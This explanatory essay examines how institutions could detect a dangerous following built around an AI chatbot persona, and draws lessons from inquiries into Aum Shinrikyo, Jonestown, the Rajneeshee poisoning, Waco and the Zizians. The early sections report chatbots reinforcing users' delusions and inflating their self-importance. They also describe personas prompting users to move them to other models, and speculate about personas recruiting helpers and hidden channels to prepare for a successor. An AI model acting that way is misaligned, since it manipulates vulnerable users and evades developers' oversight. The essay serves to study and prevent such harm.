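# What detecting a dangerous AI-cultivated following would require of institutions

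## What an AI-cultivated following is and what detecting one involves

An AI-cultivated following is a set of people whose shared beliefs and joint activity centre on an AI system that encourages them. The system is usually a chatbot, a program such as OpenAI's ChatGPT that answers typed messages. The people tend to be scattered, and any contact between them is mostly online. A following can form without anyone planning it, and the company behind the chatbot may not know it exists. "Encourages" here describes the effect of the chatbot's replies on readers, whether or not the chatbot intends it.

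AI-cultivated followings stopped being hypothetical in the spring of 2025, when ChatGPT users began to announce that a conscious, mystical character had "awakened" in their chats. Some of them set out to spread the news. Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, named these characters spiral personas, after an image that recurred in their messages, and called the loose quasi-religion around them spiralism. Little of it looks dangerous to anyone outside the conversation. As far as public reporting shows, nobody had attributed a collective attack to such a following by early December 2026. But groups with human leaders have turned violent, and it is unclear who would notice if a group without one did the same.

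### What it is easy to confuse with

A man alone with a chatbot who comes to believe that he has overturned physics may be in serious trouble, but he has no following and belongs to none. Psychiatry's definitions of delusion are of limited help in detecting a following. Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026), in *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, compare the two main diagnostic manuals. The American one, DSM-5, treats a delusion as a fixed belief that resists contrary evidence. The World Health Organization's ICD-11 adds that the belief must be demonstrably untrue or not shared by other people, and that it must fall outside what the surrounding culture accepts. Those added criteria are harder to apply once believers find each other, for example on their own chat server, because other people then share the belief. Polls cited in the paper also suggest that about one adult in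 ten thinks AI is already conscious, so the belief most typical of these groups is too common to single anyone out. A diagnosis also concerns only one patient, so a doctor can make it correctly without learning that forty other people are working from the same text.

Other groups have human leaders and use AI only as a tool. ADF Magazine reports on research by Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge, who found that Boko Haram and Islamic State West Africa Province use ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek to plan attacks and get help with weapons, and that they have specialised units and internal training for this. Both organisations would still have the same commanders and be fighting the same war without chatbots.

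The Architect is harder to classify, because a human being supplied the worldview and the audience while an AI supplied the intimacy of a private conversation. *Spiralware* (Pollak, 2026) describes how Robert Edward Grant, an entrepreneur and mystic with some 700,000 Instagram followers, announced an AI entity of that name in early 2025. It began as a customised version of ChatGPT and is now a premium feature on a streaming service. On paid pilgrimages, participants have consulted it through a phone held up among ancient stones. Nothing in Pollak's account is violent, or even unusual for spiritual tourism. A workable test is whom the members would follow if the leader and the chatbot disagreed. As long as they would follow the leader, the older ways of monitoring a group still work, because there is a named person, a business and a calendar of events to watch. If they came to follow the chatbot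 instead, the group could look almost the same from outside.

A harmless community of fans or believers is the most common thing to mistake for a dangerous following. Fans talk about a chatbot, and they become followers when they act together on suggestions in its replies. Many people make that change without hurting anyone. When OpenAI retired its GPT-4o model in August 2025, devoted users campaigned for its return and got it back within days. Lopez wonders whether the model helped bring this about, but ordinary attachment explains the campaign about as well, and it was lawful either way. She judges that many of the relationships she looked at were benign and that psychosis was the exception, though she also thinks most of them did some harm by reinforcing the user's false beliefs.

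One commenter on Lopez's essay objected to her vocabulary of parasites and hosts because it leaves out what the people believe. The commenter argued that someone who thinks a suffering mind lives in a chat window will post its strange texts on Reddit out of altruism, much as Christians share the Bible because they think it is true. Lopez replied that altruism is only part of the story, and that the chatbots had also inflated users' sense of their own importance. Whatever the proportions, the objection is useful to anyone looking for warning signs, because a person who believes that a company is about to kill a friend has a motive to act and may well state it openly.

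### How a character outlives the conversation

A chatbot runs on a large language model, which continues whatever text it receives. Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, likens such a model to an actor or author who can simulate a vast range of characters, including the helpful assistant. A persona here is a character that the conversation so far has led the model to simulate. It disappears when the user opens a new chat, unless something brings the earlier text into that chat.

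ChatGPT's memory can do that without any effort from the user. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* distinguishes details that a user has explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember from information that it draws from past chats. The second function arrived in April 2025 and, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* (2026), relies on a background process that selects what to keep. OpenAI's figure for long-term accuracy rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026, so ChatGPT should now restore a character more accurately than it did when the first spiral personas appeared. Many users credit memory for those personas, but it is probably not the whole explanation. Lopez dates the boom to the very start of April, slightly before the feature's launch, and suspects a model update in late March.

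Users can also save the text themselves. Lopez describes "seeds", short prompts that people write and test to call up this kind of character, and "spores", longer files that define one particular persona so that it can be revived later. She tried a few seeds on the newer ChatGPT 5 and got such a persona about half the time. Since seeds and spores are only text, a user can paste them into another company's chatbot. Lopez found this fairly common, and the persona's own messages had often suggested the move. Closing an account or retiring a model therefore doesn't get rid of a persona. If the user moves it to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machine, the model's developer never sees the conversations.

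The same portability explains why followers need never meet. A guru has to reach disciples in a hall or on a recording, but a chatbot talks to each user privately. Shipley, a scholar of religion, argues in *Why AI resembles a charismatic religious leader* (2026) that an AI can play the charismatic figure without a stage, a church or gathered disciples. Some of Lopez's subjects were upset to find "their" insights in other people's posts and assumed theft. More likely, strangers had separately received much the same revelation. TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026) also reports similar language across unrelated accounts and across models from different companies.

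Pollak and colleagues explain how private revelations turn into a community by drawing on the anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann, who studies how people make gods and invisible companions feel real. This normally takes months or years of practice, because the believer has to imagine both sides of the exchange. A chatbot supplies the other side at once, with no pastor or elder nearby to notice that something is going wrong. People in this heightened state often feel compelled to write, the chatbot helps them write a great deal, and others in a similar state read their posts. The most striking material is shared the most, and some of it may end up in the training data for later models. This account is plausible but rests mainly on analogy and early reports, and nobody has measured how many people go from each step to the next. Some clearly do. The Week's *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling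 into* (2025) quotes Rolling Stone on believers who work together on Reddit and Discord to spread the message.

Similar beliefs alone don't make a group, though. If a chatbot separately tells ten thousand people that they are chosen, that is a product fault for the developer to fix. Those people become a following when they start contributing to a common effort, such as maintaining a shared text, running a server, recruiting, raising money or dividing up a task. They can do this without knowing each other's names. Hypothetically, a persona could even give each of several strangers a piece of one project. The usual method of tracing who talks to whom would then fail completely, because there would be no messages between members to find.

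It is unclear whether the most harmful groups would also be the easiest to see. In *Persona Parasitology*, Douglas (2026) reasons from the biology of parasites, which tend to do less damage when they depend on a long relationship with a living host. Similarly, a persona in a lasting private relationship should be fairly mild, since it disappears if the user ends up in hospital. Personas that spread by getting people to post can do more harm and still spread, and text that reaches a training set no longer needs the user. If this is right, people who monitor public forums would be well placed to see the more harmful personas. But the prediction rests on an analogy, and Douglas lists several ways it could fail, including that texts recombine far more freely than genes. Douglas also warns against judging by tone, because a persona can be sincerely gentle and still belong to a pattern that spreads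 at its users' expense, so a moderator can infer little from a transcript full of love and non-violence.

### What "dangerous" means

A following is dangerous when its members move towards violence, build weapons or cyberattack tools, or pool money, computing power or labour for an AI's aims. Beliefs don't make a following dangerous, however strange they are, and neither does mourning a retired model or campaigning for AI rights. Lopez herself regards such campaigning as a legitimate way for an unhappy group to improve its situation.

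Pooling resources is the awkward item on that list because people may lawfully spend their savings on almost anything, whereas violence and weapons are already police matters. Read literally, the criterion would even apply to Lopez, who offers to archive other people's personas and, if she can find the funding, to run them together in a community of their own. It belongs on the list because of the worst possibility she describes, in which personas gather devoted helpers, set up hidden channels and prepare for a more capable successor. She does not think this is the most likely explanation, and her best guess is that most of what she saw spread without any malicious plan. An institution applying the criterion sensibly would ask who controls the pooled resources and whether the members are hiding what the resources are for, and would treat the answers as reasons to ask more questions before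 accusing anyone.

The harms on record so far do not involve an AI-cultivated following. *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute, identifies at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. It examines how chatbots help people prepare attacks, and so treats AI as a tool. McHugh's *When The AI Says To Kill* (2026) counts at least a dozen suicides, two murders and a mass shooting in which someone has cited contact with a chatbot as a direct or contributing factor. Two of the cases McHugh describes each involve one person and one chatbot. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide after long exchanges with ChatGPT, and Christian Faith Madison's family alleges in a lawsuit that ChatGPT fed her belief that she was a prophet. One public database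 lists 19 deaths connected to AI use between January 2025 and July 2026.

Testing has a similar focus. Jankowicz (2026) reports in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* that the Christchurch Call Foundation, set up after the 2019 mosque attacks in New Zealand, has tested 11 chatbots for the risk that they radicalise a person who brings them a grievance.

The absence of a collective attack is somewhat reassuring, because a large one would be hard to miss. But investigators could much more easily overlook its connection to a shared persona. An investigator who finds a chatbot on a suspect's phone already has an explanation, and would need a specific reason to look for other people with the same character on their phones.

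### Four steps, and who can take them

Detection, in the sense that matters here, takes more than noticing something. Four things have to happen:

1. Someone sees a sign.
2. Someone reads it as part of a group.
3. The information reaches a person with a duty to do something about it.
4. That person acts in proportion.

The whole sequence fails if any one step does. If, to use invented numbers, each of the four steps succeeds 70% of the time and they are independent, the sequence succeeds about 24% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). In practice the steps are not independent, since people pass on a worrying message more readily once they think a group is behind it. This makes the second step more important than its place on the list suggests. A police force fails to respond "in proportion" if it files a credible threat and forgets it, or if it raids a harmless spiritual group.

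No single institution is well placed for all four.

| Who | Can see | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Conversations, saved memories and account details on their own service | What users do elsewhere, chats with rival models, open-weight models on private machines |
| Social platforms | Public posts, shared links, who joins and who replies | The private chats behind the posts, activity on other platforms |
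| Families | Changes in sleep, spending, work and talk | Other members, and often the chats themselves |
| Police | Reports from the public, criminal records, devices and messages with legal authority | Most lawful conversation, and links between reports filed in different places |
| Banks | Payments, payees, sudden changes in spending | What the money is for and what the customer believes |
| Regulators | Company filings, complaints, answers to formal questions | Individual cases as they unfold |

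Families probably have the earliest but narrowest view. Raine's parents discovered the extent of his exchanges with ChatGPT only in the months after his death. NPR's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) describes a group in which people who have been through such episodes, including Allan Brooks, help one another. Such a group is one of the few places where people can compare separate cases, so a member might recognise the same persona or saved text in someone else's account. But the group exists for support and has no power to demand records.

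Developers hold records, but they don't keep all of them for long. OpenAI says it may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. If a user deletes the saved memory that told ChatGPT which character to play, and the family takes two months to work out whom to call, OpenAI may no longer have a record of it when someone asks.

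## What inquiries found after earlier cult violence

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, killing 13 people and sending about 6,000 to hospital. The investigators' failure was not due to missing records. Families had been complaining to the police about the group since 1989, and by the end of 1994 several police forces had evidence of serious crimes. Aum had begun in 1984 as a yoga school under a nearly blind acupuncturist who later took the name Shoko Asahara. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, a large Russian branch and a chemical weapons plant, though the plant never worked properly.

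American congressional investigators went to Tokyo and Moscow within months, and the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) contains their findings. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues had more time and better access when they studied Aum Shinrikyo for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (Japanese edition, *オウム真理教*, 2012). They interviewed former leaders, some of them awaiting execution.

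### Matsumoto, nine months before Tokyo

Aum had used sarin before. On the night of 27 June 1994, its members parked a converted truck in Matsumoto, about 100 miles west of Tokyo, and blew the vapour towards a dormitory for about ten minutes. Three judges due to rule on a land-fraud case against the group lived there. The judges fell ill and the court postponed its verdict, as Aum had hoped. The attack killed seven people in the neighbourhood and injured about 500.

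The police suspected a local resident, a former chemical salesman who kept various chemicals at home. Investigators thought he had made the gas by accident while mixing weedkiller for his garden, although none of his chemicals could have produced it. Witnesses had also seen people in a vehicle releasing some kind of gas, and there were traces of sarin close to the spot. The theory was still appealing because it put the source in roughly the right place and didn't require anyone to believe that private citizens were manufacturing a nerve agent and using it on purpose. While the police were treating the release as an accident, they had little reason to ask who would benefit if three judges fell ill.

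Twelve days after the Matsumoto attack, a powerful smell spread over the dairy farms around Aum's compound near Mount Fuji. Police came, but Aum refused to let them in and they did not pursue the matter. Danzig and colleagues report that a reaction vessel in the sarin plant had overflowed that day. In November, a soil sample taken near the plant contained a chemical that sarin leaves behind as it breaks down. Related compounds can have other origins, but some experts regard this one as the residue needed to prove that sarin was present. The police then had a chemical link between the Matsumoto attack and a building they knew belonged to Aum.

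By March 1995 the police had established enough of the connection to prepare raids, and the Tokyo force had obtained protective suits from the military. Aum learned of the plan. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations learned of police evidence that Asahara and his lieutenants ordered the subway attack to disrupt the searches. The attack was less deadly than it could have been because it was rushed and because Aum, fearing discovery, had thrown away its purer sarin a few months earlier.

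### Who held which piece

The evidence was spread across at least five Japanese police forces and three foreign countries. The information about untested samples in the table comes from *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* by Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the Danzig study.

| Who | What they had | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Kanagawa police | A lawyer opposing Aum vanished with his wife and baby in November 1989, and an Aum badge lay in their home. In April 1994 other lawyers reported Asahara's sermons about sarin | Police made little effort to investigate Aum |
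| Tokyo police | Samples from around an Aum building in June 1993, after about 100 people complained of fumes | Nobody tested them until after the subway attack |
| Miyazaki police | Aum members drugged and abducted an innkeeper in March 1994 | His daughter, a believer, was with him, so police held back |
| Nagano police | The Matsumoto attack | They suspected a local resident and had no information on Aum |
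| Yamanashi police | The smell at the compound in July 1994 | Aum refused them entry |
| Australian authorities | Acid in bottles marked as hand soap, in Aum members' luggage in September 1993 | Two members paid fines, and Australia refused visas for a later trip |
| Russian authorities | A lawsuit by members' parents from late 1992 | The justice ministry cancelled Aum's registration in July 1994, and a Moscow office restored it within weeks |
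| United States agencies | An Aum office in New York and purchases of American technology | A senior official told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that "they weren't on our radar screen" |

Police in Nagano had a sarin attack with no group to blame for it, while police in Kanagawa had a file on Aum, whose leader was preaching about sarin. Each file could be read innocently unless someone compared the two, and Japanese police forces, which are organized by prefecture, shared information badly. A single unit assigned to investigate Aum, whatever the crime and wherever it happened, would have connected most of the evidence in Japan.

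Parents, lawyers and a journalist, Shoko Egawa, tracked the group as a whole, but an official could easily see them as people with a grudge. Aum took them more seriously than the police did, and its members attacked Egawa with phosgene gas in September 1994 and the head of the victims' association with the nerve agent VX in January 1995.

Religious status made officials more timid. The Tokyo government at first refused to register Aum as a religious corporation because parents had objected. Members then cornered officials, demonstrated and threatened to sue the governor, and in August 1989 the government registered the group. After that, an officer who wanted to investigate a complaint had to reckon with a litigious religion that would call the investigation persecution.

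### Why the warnings seemed incredible

Much of what Aum did was ridiculous. Recruits bought Asahara's bathwater to drink. He stood for parliament in 1990, predicted victory and got 1,783 votes. Bleek recounts that members looked into plasma guns and enormous mirrors in space, and that some visited an archive in Serbia to read about earthquake machines. In 1990 members drove trucks around Tokyo, spraying what they took to be botulinum toxin near parliament and the imperial palace. Nobody fell ill or noticed the spraying. One member slipped into a fermenting tank of the supposed toxin and nearly drowned, but did not get sick.

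A group needs only one of its schemes to work, so Aum could be dangerous even though anyone who had known all this in 1993 would have had decent grounds for calling its members incompetent fantasists. If a group tries ten independent schemes, each with a one in ten chance of success, then although any particular one will probably fail, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%. Danzig and colleagues make the related point that an observer who saw only Aum's plan to mine uranium would have thought the group malicious but basically harmless, while one who saw only the chemical programme would have thought it formidable.

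Aum's failures with biological weapons were also a poor guide to its ability to make chemical ones. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that Danzig, speaking at the study's launch, said growing bacteria takes hands-on skill, whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. Aum's leading biologist was a virologist with little practical skill in handling bacteria, while its chemist had a master's degree in the right subject. Bleek concludes that a failed attack may be an early warning of a more effective one. This seems right when a group keeps trying and changes its methods, as Aum did, though many people give up after one failure.

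Even a complete account of the threat sounded implausible. A speaker in the US Senate said that before the subway attack people would have called such a scenario "impossible" (Congressional Record, 1996). An official who passes an implausible warning to superiors risks looking foolish immediately, while the harm from ignoring it is uncertain and will probably fall on someone else.

### Jonestown and Oregon

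At Jonestown the warning was specific and came from inside the leadership. Peoples Temple, an American church led by Jim Jones, had moved about a thousand people to a settlement in Guyana, and Deborah Layton Blakey was its financial secretary. On 12 May 1978 Blakey (1978) swore before an American vice consul that the Temple had plans for mass suicide by poison and for killing members who refused. *The Defection of Deborah Layton Blakey* adds that the consul, Richard McCoy, was on her flight home and by his own account advised her to take her concerns about weapons to other agencies. She repeated her warning at length that June in the *Affidavit of Deborah Layton Blakey*, which some State Department officials deliberately left unread while they considered whether to do more. Temple members responded by drafting a point-by-point *Refutation of Blakey affidavit* and signing sworn statements,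 collected in *Affidavits about defectors, critics*, in which one member described people who had left as the advocates of violence. In *Letters and notes of Lisa Layton*, Blakey's mother swore that she had given Blakey about $4,800 to bank and that Blakey had then left without telling her. An official could now treat the matter as a quarrel between former friends that also involved family money, and the only way to check was to visit a settlement that Jones controlled. Four days before the deaths, according to Digital Jonestown's *Survivor Profile*, Blakey was in Washington asking State Department officials to help the people there. More than 900 people died on 18 November 1978, among them Leo Ryan, a congressman who had gone to investigate. House staff criticised the State Department's handling of the case in their 1979 report, but they omitted Blakey's warning that the Temple would murder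 those who resisted.

Health authorities in Oregon accurately counted the victims of a 1984 salmonella attack but did not recognize that it was deliberate. In September and October, 751 people in The Dalles fell ill, most of them after eating from restaurant salad bars. Followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, who had a commune nearby, had contaminated the food to test a way of keeping voters at home during a county election. State and federal investigators considered sabotage but set it aside because nobody had claimed responsibility, they could see no motive, and they knew of no precedent. They blamed infected food handlers, which is nearly always a sensible guess for a restaurant outbreak. A file on the commune's political fights would have shown them a motive, as well as an incident that August in which two county officials fell ill after drinking water there. But the doctors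 investigating the outbreak did not have this information, which was held by other people. The crime came to light a year later only because Rajneesh publicly accused his former secretary, after which police found the same strain of salmonella in the commune's laboratory.

### How much of this is hindsight

All these signs are much easier to pick out once one knows the outcome. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of obscure historical events and told some of them what had happened. Those people rated that outcome as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. They also judged different details in the account to be important. Whoever writes an inquiry report also knows the outcome, and is open to the same errors.

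Aum bought a remote sheep station in Australia in 1993, and after the subway attack Australian police found 29 dead sheep there. In the soil nearby they detected a compound that sarin can leave behind, and they concluded that Aum had tested nerve agent on the animals. A speaker in the Senate treated this as fact in 1996, according to the Congressional Record. Danzig and colleagues left the question open. Dead sheep are not unusual in the outback, and some of these had head injuries. A chemist they consulted thought that rotting carcasses might produce the same reading, and could find no report of the test that would rule this out. The Aum chemist they interviewed had never heard of the experiment. *Death Cult Drones, Maybe*, an Arms Control Wonk blog post about Aum's supposed drones, describes how claims about the group acquire many sources that turn out to depend on one another.

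Successful predictions need similar care. In January 1995 the American analyst Kyle Olson called Matsumoto a terrorist rehearsal and expected the next sarin attack in the Tokyo subway. He was right, and the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations gave him credit. Its staff had no reason to collect failed predictions, though there were certainly some afterwards. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) describes senior figures who forecast a mass-casualty attack with weapons of mass destruction within five or ten years, and ten years passed without one. In Tokyo, a rumour that Asahara had prophesied something terrible for 15 April 1995 brought out more than 20,000 extra police, and nothing happened.

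Selection bias is a bigger problem than memory. Governments hold inquiries into disasters, so the findings can show how often angry parents or apocalyptic sermons came before one, but not how often parents complain about groups that never hurt anybody. Japan had roughly 180,000 registered religious corporations in the 1990s, and most high-demand groups never turn violent. A checklist drawn from Aum and Jonestown would therefore flag many harmless groups, such as monasteries.

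The findings about failures of procedure are more reliable than the lists of warning signs because they don't depend on knowing the outcome. A hundred people had complained about fumes from a building, so testing the samples would have been worthwhile even if the fumes had come from spoiled yeast. Reading an eleven-page sworn statement about a threat to a thousand citizens also takes little effort. The Oregon investigators have a much better excuse, since they would have had to suspect something that, as far as they knew, had never happened before.

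### Waco and the opposite mistake

Waco shows that acting early is not enough to prevent deaths. In February 1993 the US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF) raided the Branch Davidians, a religious group in Texas led by David Koresh, on suspicion that they had illegal machine guns. Koresh learned beforehand that the raid was coming. An undercover agent told his commanders that Koresh knew, and the Treasury's later review found that they went ahead anyway. Four agents and six Davidians died. The FBI then besieged the buildings for 51 days. On 19 April it used armoured vehicles to pump in tear gas, fire broke out, and 76 people died, many of them children.

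Critics argue that the siege helped cause the deaths it was meant to prevent. The FBI's behavioural advisers had warned in March that increasing the pressure could cost lives. Two scholars of religion had been trying to appeal to Koresh through his interpretation of the Bible, and on 14 April he wrote that he would come out after finishing a commentary on the Book of Revelation. The FBI thought he was stalling. Alan Stone, a psychiatrist whom the Justice Department asked to review the case, concluded that the FBI's tactics had pushed the group towards mass suicide.

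John Danforth, a former senator who investigated for the government, disagreed about responsibility. He found in 2000 that agents had neither started the fire nor shot at the Davidians that day, and he blamed Koresh and his followers. Hidden microphones had picked up Davidians talking about spreading fuel. The FBI also had some reason to doubt the April promise, since Koresh had broken an earlier one. Danforth's findings on who lit the fires are strong, but they don't settle Stone's question of whether more patience would have saved more lives, which nobody can know for certain. The decision to go ahead with the first raid is harder to defend, because the commanders had information at the time that should have stopped them.

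Police pressure both hindered Aum and provoked it to violence. Bleek reports that after police arrested three of its leaders in 1990 over a land purchase, the group became frightened and dismantled its weapons facilities. Danzig and colleagues found that even lax and occasional policing seriously disrupted Aum. But in 1995, the prospect of a large police raid prompted the subway attack. Two cases are not much evidence, but they support early, limited investigations of particular crimes rather than a large operation that the target hears about in advance.

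### A following with no compound, leader or membership list

Evidence about an AI-cultivated following would be even harder to bring together. Aum's files had a name in common, which a diligent officer could have searched for. Members of an online following may share only a persona or a saved text, which a police report on one member's threats or purchases would probably not mention. Companies and families in different countries would also hold some of the evidence, so it would be more scattered than it was among the Japanese prefectures.

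Officials could just as easily discount people who leave an AI-cultivated following. Blakey held high office and knew of an actual plan, but a former chatbot believer can usually describe only one private relationship. They may also have to admit that they believed very strange things, a difficulty that clinical and family accounts illustrate. However, they can bring transcripts as evidence, while Blakey had little to offer except her word.

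An AI-cultivated following without a compound would have no neighbours to complain about the smell and no land disputes, which were the signs that most often brought Aum to the attention of the police. It would also lack much of what turned ordinary Aum members into killers. Asahara had a follower who had doubts shut in a tiny cell for a month with his sermons playing around the clock, and he assigned crimes to several people at once so that each felt watched by the others. A chatbot can't physically confine anyone, even if it can keep them company all night. Scattered followers may therefore be less likely to reach organised murder, though the old cases can't show how much less.

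Aum's hierarchy made it easy to start and fund a weapons programme, but it also put the wrong people in charge. A following with no human leader has nobody to order such a programme, but it also has nobody for the authorities to arrest or negotiate with, and nobody who might denounce a subordinate as Rajneesh did. Aum's secrecy forced it to rely on the skills of its own believers. A capable chatbot could fill some of the gaps in a group's skills, which is a matter for present-day capability tests.

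The closest equivalent to a raid would be a company abruptly shutting down the persona. Followers who already fear for its life would see a sudden deletion as proof that they were right. We can't infer much from the campaign to bring back GPT-4o about how the most committed followers would react, because OpenAI gave in so quickly.

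## Police files on dispersed and hard-to-classify threats

The Zizians are the closest recent example of a small, mobile group that formed around online writing. American authorities link the group, a handful of mostly young computer specialists, to six deaths between November 2022 and January 2025, though by early December 2026 no court had convicted any of them of a killing. Ziz LaSota, a human rather than an AI, wrote the blog that drew them together, and they regarded AI as a danger to humanity. But they had no compound or membership list, and at least six police agencies in four states dealt with them.

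Courthouse News referred in 2025 to "six murders", which overstates what the authorities allege. Two of the dead were Zizians. A landlord shot one while, by his account, several people were trying to kill him, and a border agent shot the other.

LaSota, a computer engineering graduate, had moved to the San Francisco Bay Area to join the rationalists, a community interested in clear reasoning and the risks of AI. Her blog combined strict veganism, a theory that the two halves of a brain can have different values and genders, and an argument about retaliation. Some readers took her to mean that people should always strike back hard, even when it makes things worse, because those known to do so will seldom have to. Military planners reason similarly about deterrence, so the argument alone would have given the police little evidence of a threat.

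People who knew LaSota worried about her years before the police had a killing to investigate. A co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops for rationalists, tried to keep her off a programme, but a committee overruled the objection. CFAR stopped inviting her after more of its staff raised concerns. In November 2019 she and three others, some in robes and masks, protested at a CFAR event in Sonoma County, north of San Francisco. An emergency call led the police to believe wrongly that the protesters were armed. A SWAT team evacuated the site because of a supposed fifth protester with a hatchet, who was actually a maintenance worker. The police arrested the four protesters, who later sued the county and lost.

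After the protest, an anonymous rationalist published *The Zizians*, a website that gave the group its name and described it as "a peculiar online cult that operates in the Bay Area". A member of the rationalist community posted a second warning on the blogging platform Medium on 23 February 2023, according to Know Your Meme, a site that documents internet culture. Another member copied it to LessWrong, the community's main forum. Three people had died by then, and the next killing came almost two years later.

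| Date | What happened | Who dealt with it, and what they had | What critics had published |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | LaSota apparently drowns in a boating accident. Authorities allege that she faked her death to evade charges from the 2019 protest | The Coast Guard had a missing-person report, and Sonoma County had the protest case | *The Zizians* |
| 15 November 2022 | Several people stab Curtis Lind, an 80-year-old landlord in Vallejo, California. He shoots two of them, and Emma Borhanian dies | Vallejo police had Lind's account and two suspects. They also had contact with LaSota, but did not charge her | The same |
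| 31 December 2022 | Someone shoots Richard and Rita Zajko at home in Chester Heights, Pennsylvania | Pennsylvania State Police had a doorbell recording of a voice screaming "Mom!" and learned that the couple's daughter Michelle owned a similar gun | The same |
| 17 January 2025 | Someone stabs Lind to death outside his property | Vallejo police knew him as an important witness in the 2022 case, which had not come to trial | The same, and the warning of February 2023 |
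| 20 January 2025 | Border Patrol agent David Maland and a Zizian, Ophelia Bauckholt, die in a shootout in Coventry, Vermont | Homeland Security agents had watched Bauckholt and her companion on and off for six days | The same |
| 16 February 2025 | Maryland police arrest LaSota, Michelle Zajko and Daniel Blank on private land near Frostburg | A state trooper had a landowner's complaint and a tip from his dispatcher about a news story | The same, and by then national news coverage |

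### Where the investigations touched

The Vallejo police came across LaSota in November 2022, three months after her supposed death. A check against the missing-person report would have shown that she was alive and that a neighbouring part of California had an unresolved case against her. It is unclear whether anyone made that check at the time.

Pennsylvania had a better opportunity in January 2023. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A former Delco woman tied to the Zizians extremist group* (2026), Michelle Zajko travelled from Vermont with Blank and LaSota for her parents' funeral, and state troopers found the three at a hotel in Chester. The troopers briefly detained Zajko and Blank. LaSota refused to answer questions and spent months in custody on an obstruction charge. Officers also found that California had a warrant for LaSota. About two months after the Vallejo attack, Pennsylvania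 was therefore holding someone who had been presumed drowned, whom Vallejo police had met while investigating a stabbing, and who was now with the daughter of two murder victims. Comparing notes on LaSota would have shown officers in the two states that they might be investigating the same group.

A court then released LaSota on $10,000 of unsecured bail, which she would owe only if she failed to appear. She came to court in August 2023 but missed her next date in December. The resulting warrant was still open when Maryland police arrested her 14 months later. On paper, hers was a minor obstruction case, and courts issue many warrants for people who miss hearings in such cases.

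The guns were another connection. A Maryland prosecutor said in court that Michelle Zajko had bought the weapons that Bauckholt and her companion, Teresa Youngblut, had with them in Vermont (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Zajko was already a person of interest in her parents' deaths, but that would not have stopped a sale, because American background checks look for things such as convictions and indictments, not a detective's suspicion.

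The Vermont file began when a hotel employee in Lyndonville told the police that two guests were wearing black tactical gear and that one was openly carrying a holstered gun, which is legal there. Homeland Security agents spoke to the pair, who said little except that they were looking to buy property. On 20 January a government database wrongly showed that Bauckholt's visa had expired, and Maland stopped their car for an immigration check. If the agents had known that a person of interest in a double murder had supplied the guns, they could have planned the stop very differently.

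The links emerged within days of a federal agent's death. Reporters in Vallejo found a marriage licence connecting Youngblut with the man accused of killing Lind. By 31 January, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) had reported that investigators wanted to question Michelle Zajko about deaths in both Pennsylvania and Vermont. Most of the information connecting her to the two cases was old, but investigators now had a reason to put it together and enough people to do so.

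The Maryland arrests depended on a news story. WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026) describes how a landowner found strangers in black living in box trucks near his home and called the state police. The trooper who responded, Brandon Jeffries, testified that his dispatcher had mentioned an Associated Press article about the Zizians from the day before. Jeffries told the landowner to search for the word online. LaSota offered to leave, which might have ended an ordinary trespass call, but Jeffries insisted on identifying the three first and arrested them when they refused to give their names.

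Their critics invented the word he searched for, and the people it describes don't accept it. Michelle Zajko wrote from jail that they do not call themselves Zizians and that LaSota is her friend, not her leader. An officer who asked them in 2023 whether they belonged to a group could truthfully have recorded that they said no. The label can also harm the people it is applied to. Blank's lawyer argues that a court should not keep him in jail because of the company he was in when police arrested him. That argument deserves serious consideration because the charges against him in Maryland concern trespass, guns and drugs.

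### What a joined-up file could have achieved

Knowing about Vallejo in 2023 probably would not have led to an earlier murder charge in Pennsylvania, because it would not have supplied the evidence that detectives lacked. They suspected Michelle Zajko almost at once, but forensic examiners could not at first tell whether her gun had fired the cartridge cases in her parents' house. The match came in late 2025, from cases that investigators found near trees behind her Vermont home, where she had practised shooting. Prosecutors also cite a list on her phone of things that had gone wrong, including the failure to pick up cartridge cases.

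Connecting the cases earlier could have helped protect people, however. Lind had survived one attempt on his life, and prosecutors allege that his killer wanted to stop him from testifying. If the Vallejo police had known that associates of his alleged attackers were under suspicion for two further killings, they would have had strong grounds to treat him as in danger. The slow trial added to the danger because it left him waiting to testify for more than two years.

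An officer who read the rationalists' warnings in 2023 would have seen a bitter quarrel inside a small subculture, from people with every reason to dislike LaSota. Online communities produce many such denunciations, and these look prophetic only in hindsight. Police files can show who knew what and when, so they are unusually good evidence about why nobody connected two crimes. But like the inquiries into Aum and Jonestown, they are poor evidence about how alarmed anyone should have been, because the files on similar groups that never hurt anybody don't become public.

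Police could take the denunciations seriously without believing them, because an officer could check some of the claims in an afternoon, such as whether LaSota was alive and which courts wanted her.

### The state of the prosecutions

| Case | Accused | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The 2022 attack on Lind | Alexander Leatham and Suri Dao | Trial due in January 2027 |
| Lind's death in 2025 | Maximilian Snyder | Murder charge. Awaiting trial at the start of 2026 |
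| The Zajko killings | Michelle Zajko | Charges of murder, burglary and conspiracy since June 2026. She denies killing her parents |
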